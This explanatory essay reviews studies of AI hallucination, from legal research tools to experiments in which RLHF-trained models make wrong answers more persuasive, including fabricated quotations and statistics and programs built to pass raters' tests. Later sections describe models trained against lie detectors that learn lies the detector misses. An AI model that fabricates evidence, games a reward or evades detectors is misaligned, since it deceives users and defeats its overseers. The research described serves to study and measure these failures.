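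Westlaw's tool may filter more aggressively. Its citator, KeyCite, puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point, and Magesh and colleagues never saw the tool cite a red-flagged case in the answers they graded. In numerous instances, however, it stated rules from overruled cases without a citation. They suspect that the tool writes the sentence first, adds citations in a second pass, and leaves out the flagged ones. One answer repeated an exception from a Missouri appeals decision that the state's supreme court had overruled, and the decision appeared only in the search results below the answer. If the answer had cited the decision, the reader would have seen a red flag. If the researchers are right about the design, this is a small case of displacement, but they inferred the design from the tool's outputs and could not test it by switching the filter off.

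### The Stanford test

Stanford HAI summarised the study in *AI on Trial*. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so the first version, in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that draws only on the company's own guides and articles for lawyers. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a company spokesperson objected that the product was not intended for researching primary law. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) complained that the paper quoted Dahn's "nearly zero" against a product he had not been talking about. LexisNexis advertised its lead over Thomson Reuters in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers ran their questions on the Westlaw tool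 in late May. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) covered the revised paper, which a journal published in 2025.

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not later pick the ones that made the products look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice papers. Seventy had answers that depended on place or time, such as questions on which federal appeals courts disagree. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for plain facts, such as who wrote an opinion. For comparison, the researchers also gave the questions to GPT-4 without retrieval, telling it to cite cases and not to hedge unless it had to.

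The researchers graded every answer by hand, first for correctness. Any false statement, even an immaterial one, made an answer incorrect. They then graded the correct answers as grounded, misgrounded or, if key points had no citation, ungrounded. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or ungrounded. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85.4% of them.

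| Answers to 202 questions | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4, no retrieval | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but only Lexis+ AI also gave more accurate answers. Westlaw's tool produced 21 fewer hallucinated answers than GPT-4 and 34 more incomplete ones. Its complete answers were about as likely to contain an error as GPT-4's.

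Length explains part of the gap in hallucination rates between the two leading products. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI 219, so Westlaw's had more chances to contain an error and took longer to check. If every word carried the same risk of error, lengthening the Lexis+ AI answers to 350 words would raise their hallucination rate among complete answers from 21% to about 31%, well below Westlaw's 44%.

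The researchers compared each product's answers with the documents it had retrieved, and assigned one or more likely causes to each hallucinated answer.

| Share of each product's hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (wrong place, court or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
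| Faulty reasoning from the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's errors came mostly from failing to find the right source, and those of Westlaw's tool mostly from misreading it. A better search engine would therefore reduce Westlaw's errors less. Sycophancy, the failure that worried researchers in 2023, probably caused few of these errors, since the products often corrected a false premise or declined to answer.

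### Wrong answers with real sources

The article gives only a combined figure for hallucinated answers, without separating the misgrounded ones from those that were simply false. The grading would also have hidden many misgrounded citations, because when an answer misstated the law and cited a real case for it, the researchers recorded only the misstatement. Their grading form had a label for sources that do not exist, but the article does not report how often they used it.

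Magesh and colleagues print twenty hallucinations from the three products, ten of them from Westlaw's. Unlike the brief in *Mata*, none cites an invented case. The closest is an answer from Westlaw's tool that quotes a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate types of failure, so they give a rough idea of how common invented cases are but can't support a percentage.

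Several answers state the opposite of the law. The Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* that a lender's receipt of collateral is not the return of part of the loan money, but Westlaw's tool gave the opposite holding. It also attributed to the Alaska Supreme Court a trial court ruling that the supreme court had reversed. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as in force, citing *Byrd v. State*, the decision that struck it down. Other answers mixed up the courts, including one in which the Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which it has no power to do.

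Magesh and colleagues call such errors insidious and "potentially more dangerous than fabricating a case outright" because they are harder to spot. The citation may also discourage a lawyer from reading the case, because it makes the answer look already checked. Anyone who reads the *Byrd* decision to the end will discover the mistake in the answer, but a reader who checks only that the case exists and mentions the camping law will be reassured.

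### Thomson Reuters's reply

*Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (Artificial Lawyer, June 2024) reports a response from Thomson Reuters that put the accuracy of its Westlaw tool at about 90%. The figure came from internal tests on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn, who wrote the response, suggested that the Stanford study had found more errors because it included kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

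He may be right. Magesh and colleagues meant their questions to be hard and did not present 33% as the error rate in ordinary use. Ten of the 202 questions asked for a perfectly formatted citation, and the graders marked an answer wrong if the year was off by one. The two results are also closer than 90% and 42% suggest, because a quarter of the Westlaw answers in the study were incomplete, not false. Counting only errors, the rates are roughly 10% and 33%. But Thomson Reuters published neither its questions nor its grading criteria with the 90% figure, so outsiders cannot tell how it graded an answer that got the law right but cited the wrong case. By August 2024, customers had asked the tool more than 1.5 million questions. At the company's own error rate, about 150,000 of the answers would contain an inaccuracy.

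In an essay that August, Dahn considered the harm that errors do and sorted them into wrong references in correct answers, wrong statements in otherwise correct answers, and answers that are wrong throughout. He thought that wrong references do little harm because they are "easy to detect when researchers review the primary law cited", and that isolated wrong statements tend to contradict the rest of the answer. He was more worried about answers that are entirely wrong, which he called rare. He conceded that checking the sources cited in those answers does not always expose the error, and that customers may worry more about real cases that don't fit the question than about invented ones.

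Dahn calls wrong references easy to detect, and the Stanford team calls them difficult to spot. They agree that someone has to read the case to detect one, but disagree about whether people will. The lawyers Dahn's company consulted before the launch said they would never trust an AI answer without checking the sources, and he argued that a lawyer who reads nothing, as in *Mata*, cannot be the standard for judging a research product. Magesh and colleagues reply in effect that checking every proposition by hand uses up the time the product was supposed to save. Neither side had measured how much lawyers check. Dahn himself wrote that even at a 1% error rate, lawyers would still need to check every answer. That is sound advice, but it means checking about a hundred answers for each bad one.

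### What a comparison of products can establish

The study gives some support to the composition effect. The products built to prevent invented cases hallucinated less than GPT-4, and nearly all the errors the researchers chose to print were misuses of real sources. But without a count for each kind of error, the size of the shift is unknown. The study provides no evidence about reduced checking, because no practising lawyers used the answers.

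To test for displacement, we would need to know how many of GPT-4's 87 hallucinated answers misused a real source. If we assume that all 34 of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers did, then Lexis+ AI reduced the number of these hard-to-notice errors if GPT-4 made more than 34 of them, and increased it if GPT-4 made fewer. Under the same assumption, the threshold for Westlaw's tool would be 66. The researchers released the answers and grades for half of their questions, so someone could re-read those and make a partial count.

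Even a full count would compare different products at a single moment. Westlaw's tool comes closest to a controlled comparison because it appears to run on GPT-4, but nobody outside the company knows which version it used or what instructions it gave the model. The results varied by task. When asked who wrote an opinion, GPT-4 hallucinated on nine questions out of ten and Westlaw's tool on none, mostly because it declined to answer. On twenty questions about well-known rules, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright law, GPT-4 hallucinated once and Westlaw's tool nine times. Retrieval might have contributed to those errors by giving the model cases to misread on rules it could otherwise state correctly. It can't be the whole explanation, because Lexis+ AI also used retrieval and made no errors on the same questions. Magesh and colleagues warn that these groups are too small for reliable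 statistics, and a gap picked out of fifteen tasks will tend to look bigger than it is.

Of the study's questions, the 22 with false premises come closest to the invented example of a model with no authority to cite. Some asked for a case that held the opposite of what courts had held, and others asked for a case supporting an absurd claim, such as that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from a solar panel. GPT-4 hallucinated on two of them, Lexis+ AI on four and Westlaw's tool on five. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on only one but gave incomplete answers to twenty. The higher counts for Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool fit the idea that retrieval supplies plausible but unsuitable cases. But with so few questions, chance could easily explain the difference from GPT-4, and every system avoided hallucinating on most of them.

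### Later tests of legal products

LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI soon after the Stanford team finished testing the first, so the 2024 figures describe products that changed long ago. The most substantial later test is *VLAIR*, published in October 2025 by Vals AI, a US evaluation company. It put 200 questions from large law firms to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing their source.

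The three legal products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. Vals AI graded sources separately as "authoritativeness", and the legal products led ChatGPT on that measure by an average of six points. This suggests that a specialist database now improves citations more than answers. ChatGPT sometimes said it could not find a particular judgment and then answered from memory anyway, and the graders could give those answers partial credit. All the AI products beat the lawyers on both measures.

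An authoritativeness score, however, combines whether the sources are valid, relevant and sufficient in number, so it doesn't show how many citations were misgrounded. An answer can lose points for having too few citations or for misusing one. Vals AI also removed links to proprietary databases before grading, to hide which product had written each answer, and this must have made some citations harder to check. The questions told the products which jurisdictions to search, which removes a common cause of misgrounded citations. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

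Neither of the two big publishers appears in the results, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). LexisNexis had already withdrawn from an earlier Vals AI study, saying in Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) that a major upgrade had made the analysis out of date. Upgrades do make published tests out of date, but a company that can withdraw whenever it upgrades never has to publish a bad score, so the published results probably overstate how well legal AI products perform overall.

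One randomised trial came closer to testing how a retrieval product affects finished legal work. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* reports that Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete legal tasks using Vincent AI (a legal product with retrieval), OpenAI's o1-preview (without retrieval), or no AI. Students who used Vincent AI produced hallucinations at about the same rate as students without AI, while those who used o1-preview produced more. This result favours retrieval on the total number of errors. But Vincent AI and o1-preview differ in much more than retrieval, so the trial doesn't show how the same model would have performed without the database.

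## 2024 and 2025: an experiment on misleading answers and the failed replication

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the same models before and after feedback-based training, which is impossible when testing finished legal products. The study used about 150 hours of human judging. After training, the models were no more accurate, but people accepted their wrong answers far more often. ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, published the paper in 2025. Late that year, three other researchers reported that the model had hardly any chance of learning to answer correctly on one of the paper's two tasks.

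### Two tasks and three kinds of reward

The first task was reading comprehension, using QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a little under 4,000 words). The researchers kept two of the four possible answers to each question, the right one and the wrong one with the most votes. The model had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five readers with no time limit had already determined the right answers, so the researchers could grade the model without relying on the people it might be misleading.

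The second task was programming on APPS, a set of hard algorithm problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

Wen and colleagues used two small models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek Coder for programming. They first trained the models to imitate human-written arguments and sample programs, then trained them further using feedback-based rewards that differed between setups. For reading, they tried a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's verdicts on earlier arguments of the same kind, and a general one built from 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two chatbots' answers.

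Because there was no large collection of human verdicts on programs to learn from, the researchers used a crude substitute. People in a pilot study ran an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule predicted the raters' later verdicts better than the programs' actual correctness did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.49), and almost as well as the raters predicted one another's (0.63).

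In the human study, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. No participant knew which version of the model had produced an answer or saw the same question twice. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts.

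### What the raters accepted

| Before → after feedback-based training | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that raters approved | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

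Accuracy barely changed in any of the three setups. With the general reward, Wen and colleagues measured a 1.8-point drop in accuracy and a 9.4-point rise in approval.

The last row is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that a reviewer judges right. The paper's abstract gives the increase as "24.1%" for reading and "18.3%" for programming, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the rate rose by 59% for reading and 62% for programming. Gizmodo reported that people were "24 percent more likely" to approve a wrong answer, which is less than half the relative increase for reading.

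Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each setup. This makes the comparison fair, because the two answers to each question are both wrong and differ only in persuasiveness. In the formula from the opening section, *n* stayed almost constant while *d*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, fell from 59% to 35% in the first setup.

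Reduced checking can't explain the drop. Raters on the reading task used their full three minutes with both versions. Those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The answers themselves changed, in a way that fits the definition of displacement, because errors that people tended to miss replaced errors that they tended to catch.

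The programming result rests on only ten raters. Nine of them did worse on the trained model's programs, and the difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The reading result is firmer (p = 0.003 with either reward), but these raters were never very good at the task. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers also counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection, so some of the rise could come from raters who moved from unsure to mildly persuaded.

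As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for true correctness, which real developers seldom have. Accuracy went up, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. On the reading task, the model's explanations stayed unconvincing, and raters often chose "not sure". This suggests that training hard against a reward produces persuasive errors only when such errors can earn the reward.

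### What made the wrong answers persuasive

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. On a question about open-access journals, which are free to read, the untrained model gave loose general reasoning for the wrong answer. The trained model gave the same answer but supported it with what looked like quotations from the passage, including figures on how much open access would add to the British and Australian economies. Wen and colleagues describe the statistics as fabricated. The rater agreed with the answer, explaining that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

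Other arguments quoted real text that didn't support the conclusion, which is the closest the experiment comes to a misgrounded citation. In one story, the question is whether beings called the Belphins are robots or aliens. Both the untrained and trained models wrongly chose aliens and quoted fragments of the story as proof. The rater who judged the untrained model's argument noticed that the quoted text didn't rule out robots, but the rater who judged the trained model's argument thought it gave all the evidence needed.

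The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The untrained model's arguments sometimes supported one answer at the start and the other at the end, which immediately showed that they were unreliable.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote, usually three to five, while the untrained model's wrong programs tended to fail the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the raters had to rely on tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the raters approved the trained model's, which passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but recognized the untrained model's as wrong, though it passed 58.3%.

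One pair of programs matches the question of detectable and undetectable errors almost exactly. The programs had to determine whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The untrained model's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that there were two, a mistake that experienced programmers look for first, and the rater spotted it. The trained model's program didn't make that mistake but was still wrong, and it passed all five tests the rater wrote for it.

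The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the pattern and didn't count how often each kind of error occurred. In the examples, invented and misused evidence both continued and became more convincing, so they don't show one replacing the other. Simple software could have caught some of the errors that got through, since a word search of the passage would have exposed a made-up quotation.

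Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector called a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its answers. The same method had almost perfectly spotted bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them when it saw a trigger. On the models in this experiment, it did little better than guessing.

### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

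Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the experiment. They ran the released code on the reading task with the general reward and reproduced the published pattern of rising reward and slipping accuracy. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Even the starting model that Wen's team had released chose B 88.5% of the time, which the team hadn't known.

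One possible reason is that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o isn't a perfect judge, but it picked the right answer 95% of the time when given the full story.

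The reward model received even less information: the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. It could learn what a good argument sounds like, but it could not check whether the argument was true.

Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper mentions neither limitation. They are right that it doesn't mention the shortened stories. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though the code gave that model at least the opening. A reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

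The reading task therefore unintentionally resembled the invented example of a model with no authority to cite. On nearly nine in ten questions, the model couldn't work out the answer, and the scorer couldn't tell. The task was harsher in one respect, because the model had to choose A or B and couldn't admit that it didn't know. Almost the only way left to earn more reward was to guess and then argue well.

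### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full story available to both the language model and the reward model. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason step by step before answering, whereas the model in the original experiment answered first and then defended its choice. This time reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, while in the original it went from about 52% to about 50%.

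The full stories explain only part of the reversal. In another run, the researchers kept the new model and the step-by-step reasoning but went back to shortened stories and a reward model without the text. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it no longer fell as reward rose. The full text therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the new prompts were enough to stop the decline. No run separated the effects of the model and the prompts, and none gave the story to only the language model or only the reward model.

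The new prompts included something like a citation filter. They instructed the reward model not to trust quotations unless they were marked "verified", which meant they matched the story word for word. The description implies that the run with shortened stories used the same prompts. If so, verifying quotations did little to improve accuracy when the reward model couldn't read the surrounding text.

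The larger gap is that Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They measured how many answers were wrong, but not how many of the wrong ones people would accept. The 28% of answers that were still wrong after the corrected training might have been just as persuasive as the wrong answers in the original experiment. The table below shows what would follow if they were, using the acceptance rates that Wen and colleagues measured.

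| Per 100 reading answers, general reward | Wrong | Share of wrong answers accepted | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before training | 48 | 46.7% | 22 |
| Original, after training | 50 | 70.2% | 35 |
| Corrected, before training | 51 | 46.7% (assumed) | 24 |
| Corrected, after training | 28 | 70.2% (assumed) | 20 |

Even on that pessimistic assumption, the number of unnoticed errors falls slightly, because there are far fewer errors overall. The training would do net harm only if people accepted more than about 85% of the remaining wrong answers. The share of errors that go unnoticed would still rise steeply, as it did in the citation filter example.

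Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups. They see no reason the task-specific reward would behave differently, since that reward model was never given the stories either, but they didn't test it. Each corrected run took eight high-end processors about three days, which was a lot for an academic budget.

Chandna and colleagues looked at the programming task only briefly. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. They suggest the limit may have rewarded dense programs, which would help explain why raters found them hard to read. But they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect, so the flaws weaken the programming result but don't overturn it. The result also has a simpler explanation than the reading result. The reward checked two easy tests, so the model learned to write programs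 that pass easy tests, and the raters also checked a few easy tests.

### Could real raters have read the source?

The forum version of the critique (2025), posted on 1 December, includes a reply from Wen's team. They wrote that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer they rate. They cited earlier experiments in which human judges also worked without the passage. They added that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that companies without the computing budgets of the largest labs may have to do it. They also said they had never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded deception as such.

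The point about time is a good one, since one of these passages takes about fifteen minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the raters had three minutes. But even in three minutes, a rater can look for a quoted sentence or read around a name, and the reward model could do neither. Chandna and colleagues note that the judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

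The reply is less convincing about the language model. A rater's lack of time is no reason to hide most of the story from the model that has to answer. Limited computing power is a reason, but Llama 3.1, which could process 128,000 tokens, came out a couple of months before the paper. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to study what emerges from "standard, innocuous practices". Reward models that can't check facts may well be standard, but a developer would normally try to avoid training a model mostly on questions it can't answer.

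The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. When a model usually can't find the right answer and the scorer can't check it, feedback-based training can make wrong answers more convincing to people without making them rarer. The human judgments behind that finding are sound measurements of those particular models, but they don't show that ordinary feedback-based training has the same effect, and the one corrected run points the other way on accuracy. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from their own users' feedback, which they distinguish from the ratings of paid annotators.

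### From stories to case law

Neither study used legal tasks, so any application to law is an inference. People who rate legal memos for training without opening the cited cases are in much the same position as the original reward model, because they can judge little beyond whether the argument sounds right. Having the cases open would put them closer to the corrected setup. The reply from Wen's team is persuasive here because a single opinion can be longer than one of the QuALITY stories, and a memo may cite dozens of opinions.

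But the parallel has two sides, since the model writing the memo may or may not have the cases either.

| | Scorer can check against the source | Scorer can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the source | Corrected run: accuracy up from 49% to 72% | Not tested |
| Model mostly lacks the source | Wen's control with a perfect reward: accuracy up, acceptance of wrong answers up much less | Original run: accuracy flat, acceptance of wrong answers up from 47% to 70% |

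The control belongs in the lower left only if it used the same shortened stories, which seems likely but isn't stated. If it did, only the reward differed between the control and the original run, which makes the control the best evidence that the scorer's knowledge matters separately from the model's.

The combination that matters most for legal products hasn't been tested. A retrieval system gives the model the text of real cases, and hurried raters may score its answers without opening those cases. LexisNexis, for instance, has tuned its models on its legal experts' ratings, and the effect of that tuning would depend on how much of the cited law those experts read. A model that has the cases can give a correct answer, so the pressure to bluff should be weaker than in the original experiment. But if raters can't tell a sound citation from a misgrounded one, their scores won't train the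 model to prefer the sound one, except where it happens to read better.

Giving the reward model the cases is much easier than giving a person time to read them, since software can process a long opinion in seconds. But access to the cases may not be enough, because a reward model trained on evaluations by people who never opened them could still copy those people's mistakes.

Every QuALITY question in the corrected run had a right answer among the two options, and the full story was enough to find it. A lawyer, however, may ask for a case that doesn't exist, and then no amount of source text would make a sound citation possible. As in the invented example, the outcome would depend partly on how well an answer scores for admitting that no case was found.

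### A related test in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study since. The closest later work, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), covers American case law and scientific and medical literature. Naboulsi put 900 questions to openly available models at successive stages of training. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure sources, and a third had no sources, so any citation would be a fabrication.

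Fabrication rose from 4.8% in models trained only to continue text to 56.7% in models with further training. Across the first twelve models, asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 points more in the further-trained models than in the others. Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that used only surface features of citations and did not check whether the sources existed. It scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

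This is what one would expect if training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced. But Naboulsi had also preregistered a prediction that the rise would be concentrated where the incentive to invent a source is strongest, and it wasn't. That is some evidence against the idea that the pressure is strongest on questions a model can't answer. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, even when told to supply citations they didn't have.

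The study also provides limited evidence on displacement, because it measured whether sources existed and not whether real sources supported the text. It shows, however, that further training does not guarantee fewer invented citations. Some of the rates are probably too high, because the automated judge became less able to confirm real works during the study. The introduction also lists the Stanford team's figures of 17% to 33% for legal products among its rates of fabricated citations, although those figures counted false and misgrounded answers of every kind. Naboulsi's verdict on whether the reward causes fake citations is "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training and observing the effect on the model.

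## 2025 and 2026: training models against error detectors

In 2025 and 2026, several teams changed the reward used in training and measured the effect, though not on court cases. Some added an automatic error detector to the training process, much as a legal publisher might add a citation checker. Others rewarded the model for admitting ignorance. A detector catches only some errors, so a model trained against one can raise its score either by giving correct answers or by making errors the detector misses.

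### Two points for a lie that gets through

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025), of the safety organization FAR.AI, deliberately rewarded the second way more. They used commercial models to write about 65,000 short scenarios, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one, a company's finance chief asks an AI system whether anything unusual has happened with its recommendations. The system's instructions include a log entry about a glitch that showed unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer reports the glitch and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counted as deceptive only if the text in front of the model directly contradicted it. These lies are therefore fairly similar to misgrounded citations, since anyone who reads the source can see the problem.

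The lie detector was a probe, the kind of classifier that did little better than guessing on the models Wen's team trained. Here it worked well, after learning from a small set of answers (5% of the total) already marked true or false. It then helped to label the remaining pairs. The labels imitated a cheap rater who falls for lies, backed up by an expert who steps in whenever the detector raises an alarm. A lie that the detector missed scored 2, a truthful answer 1, and a lie that it caught −1. Under the usual σ curve, the simulated rater prefers an uncaught lie to the truth about 73% of the time and a caught lie about 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for caught lies, but its own scores work out to 12%, the figure in a 2026 follow-up.)

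If a model could not tell which of its lies the detector would catch, the scores would make lying a poor bet. With a catch rate of *c*, the average lie earns

2 × (1 − *c*) − *c* = 2 − 3*c*

which beats the 1 point for honesty only when *c* is below one third. A detector that catches 70% of lies ought to be more than enough, because the average lie then earns −0.1.

With one common training method, the share of deceptive answers rose above 85% once the detector's average catch rate fell below about 75%. Nearly all of these lies got past the detector used in training, and each one that did earned the full 2 points. This fits the definition of displacement, because lies that the detector missed replaced lies that it caught. The average catch rate came from testing the detector on lies the model hadn't written, before the model had any reason to evade it.

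### What kept the models honest

The same scores also produced mostly honest models under other conditions. These three runs illustrate the range:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labeling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (the model tries out its own answers) | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO (the model learns from fixed pairs) | 82% | 15% |

The catch rate made the largest difference. Cundy and Gleave think that a very good detector leaves too few successful lies in the data for the reward model to learn to reward lying. The resulting honesty is somewhat fragile, since a better-informed reward model generally led to more deception at the same catch rate. Raising the catch rate from about 68% to 91% also raised the share of truthful answers flagged from 0.1% to 1%, and each flagged answer goes to the expensive expert.

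How much the model explored during training also mattered. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the reward model's scores for them. In DPO, it learns from pairs of answers that someone else wrote beforehand. Models trained with DPO gave deceptive answers less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates. At a catch rate of 82%, the labels favored the lie in roughly 23% of pairs, and the DPO model lied in 15% of its answers. It seems to have learned that lies were sometimes favored, but not which lies would succeed. However, developers often prefer methods with more exploration because they tend to produce more capable models.

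The last condition was a strong KL penalty, described earlier, to keep the model close to an honest starting model. At a catch rate of about 70%, strengthening the penalty pushed deception towards zero, while cutting it to less than half its default strength left about 90% of answers deceptive and uncaught. At a catch rate of about 90%, the penalty mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the largest developers can rely on this protection, because training for reasoning models uses ever weaker penalties.

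They also recommend keeping a separate detector that isn't used in training. Even their original detector was still somewhat useful after one of the failed runs. Many of the lies that passed it scored higher than honest answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught them, but with more false alarms.

The experiment shows what training can do once a bad incentive exists. It assumed that incentive instead of measuring it, so the 85% figure is little guide to how often real training produces lies. The only rater was simulated, and it preferred every uncaught lie to the truth by the same margin. In the preference data that Sharma's team studied, by contrast, truthfulness made an answer more likely to be chosen.

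### A 99% catch rate and a 14% leak

A larger FAR.AI team repeated the experiment on models of up to 405 billion parameters in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026). To compare sizes, they kept each trained model the same distance from its starting model. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the labeled data, 34% of the smallest Llama model's answers were lies that the detector missed, compared with 14% of the largest model's.

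The trend is encouraging, since many people would have expected bigger models to be better at evading a detector. But 14% is high for a detector that misses 1% of lies. If the researchers counted misses at the same threshold, even a model that lied in every answer would get only 1% past the detector, provided its lies were like those in the labeled data. So either training had favored lies the detector was bad at catching, or the detector worked less well on the model's own wording. In both cases, the detector's catch rate on the labeled data was a poor guide to how many of the model's lies it would miss.

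The detectors' false alarm rates also depended on their training data. At a catch rate of 90%, a detector trained on the same kind of conversation flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Hollinsworth and colleagues report in their summary that detectors trained on other collections of lies flagged 3.7% to 14% of the Llama answers, and that detectors trained on one of those collections flagged 43% to 67% of the Qwen answers. A developer with that many false alarms would be tempted to make the detector flag fewer answers. Doing so lowers the catch rate, and a low catch rate is what produced the dishonest models in the earlier experiment.

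Rejecting flagged answers outright saved money, and it worked about as well as sending them to an expert as long as false alarms were rare. A citation filter that deletes every case it can't find also avoids paying for expert review by rejecting whatever it flags.

### Goodfire's probes and the 58% reduction

An experiment by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, had a much better outcome. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to deal with false claims in its own long answers. The questions covered subjects such as biography, medicine and law, and some asked for citations.

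A larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first used web search to label the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or unsupported. Probes then learned to predict those labels from Gemma's internal activity. When a probe flagged a claim during training, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. In one example, Gemma wrote that Babe Ruth had won the World Series 12 times, then corrected the number to 7 mid-answer. The reward combined other probes' scores for the retraction or correction with checks on style and relevance.

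The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers, training removed 10 by changing what Gemma first wrote. Inserting corrections into the answer while Gemma was writing it prevented another 35, partly because later claims no longer built on an early mistake. Correcting or retracting individual errors removed another 12.5. The original Gemma with the same probes and inserted corrections had 31% fewer hallucinations, so much of the benefit did not depend on training.

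Gemma achieved this without saying less. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, or 59.1 with corrections inserted. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on one test of general knowledge.

The researchers also broke down what happened to the hallucinations that Gemma still produced. The probes flagged 56% of them and missed 44%. Gemma properly corrected 22% of the flagged ones, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. Applied to the 55 hallucinations left out of the original 100, these figures give:

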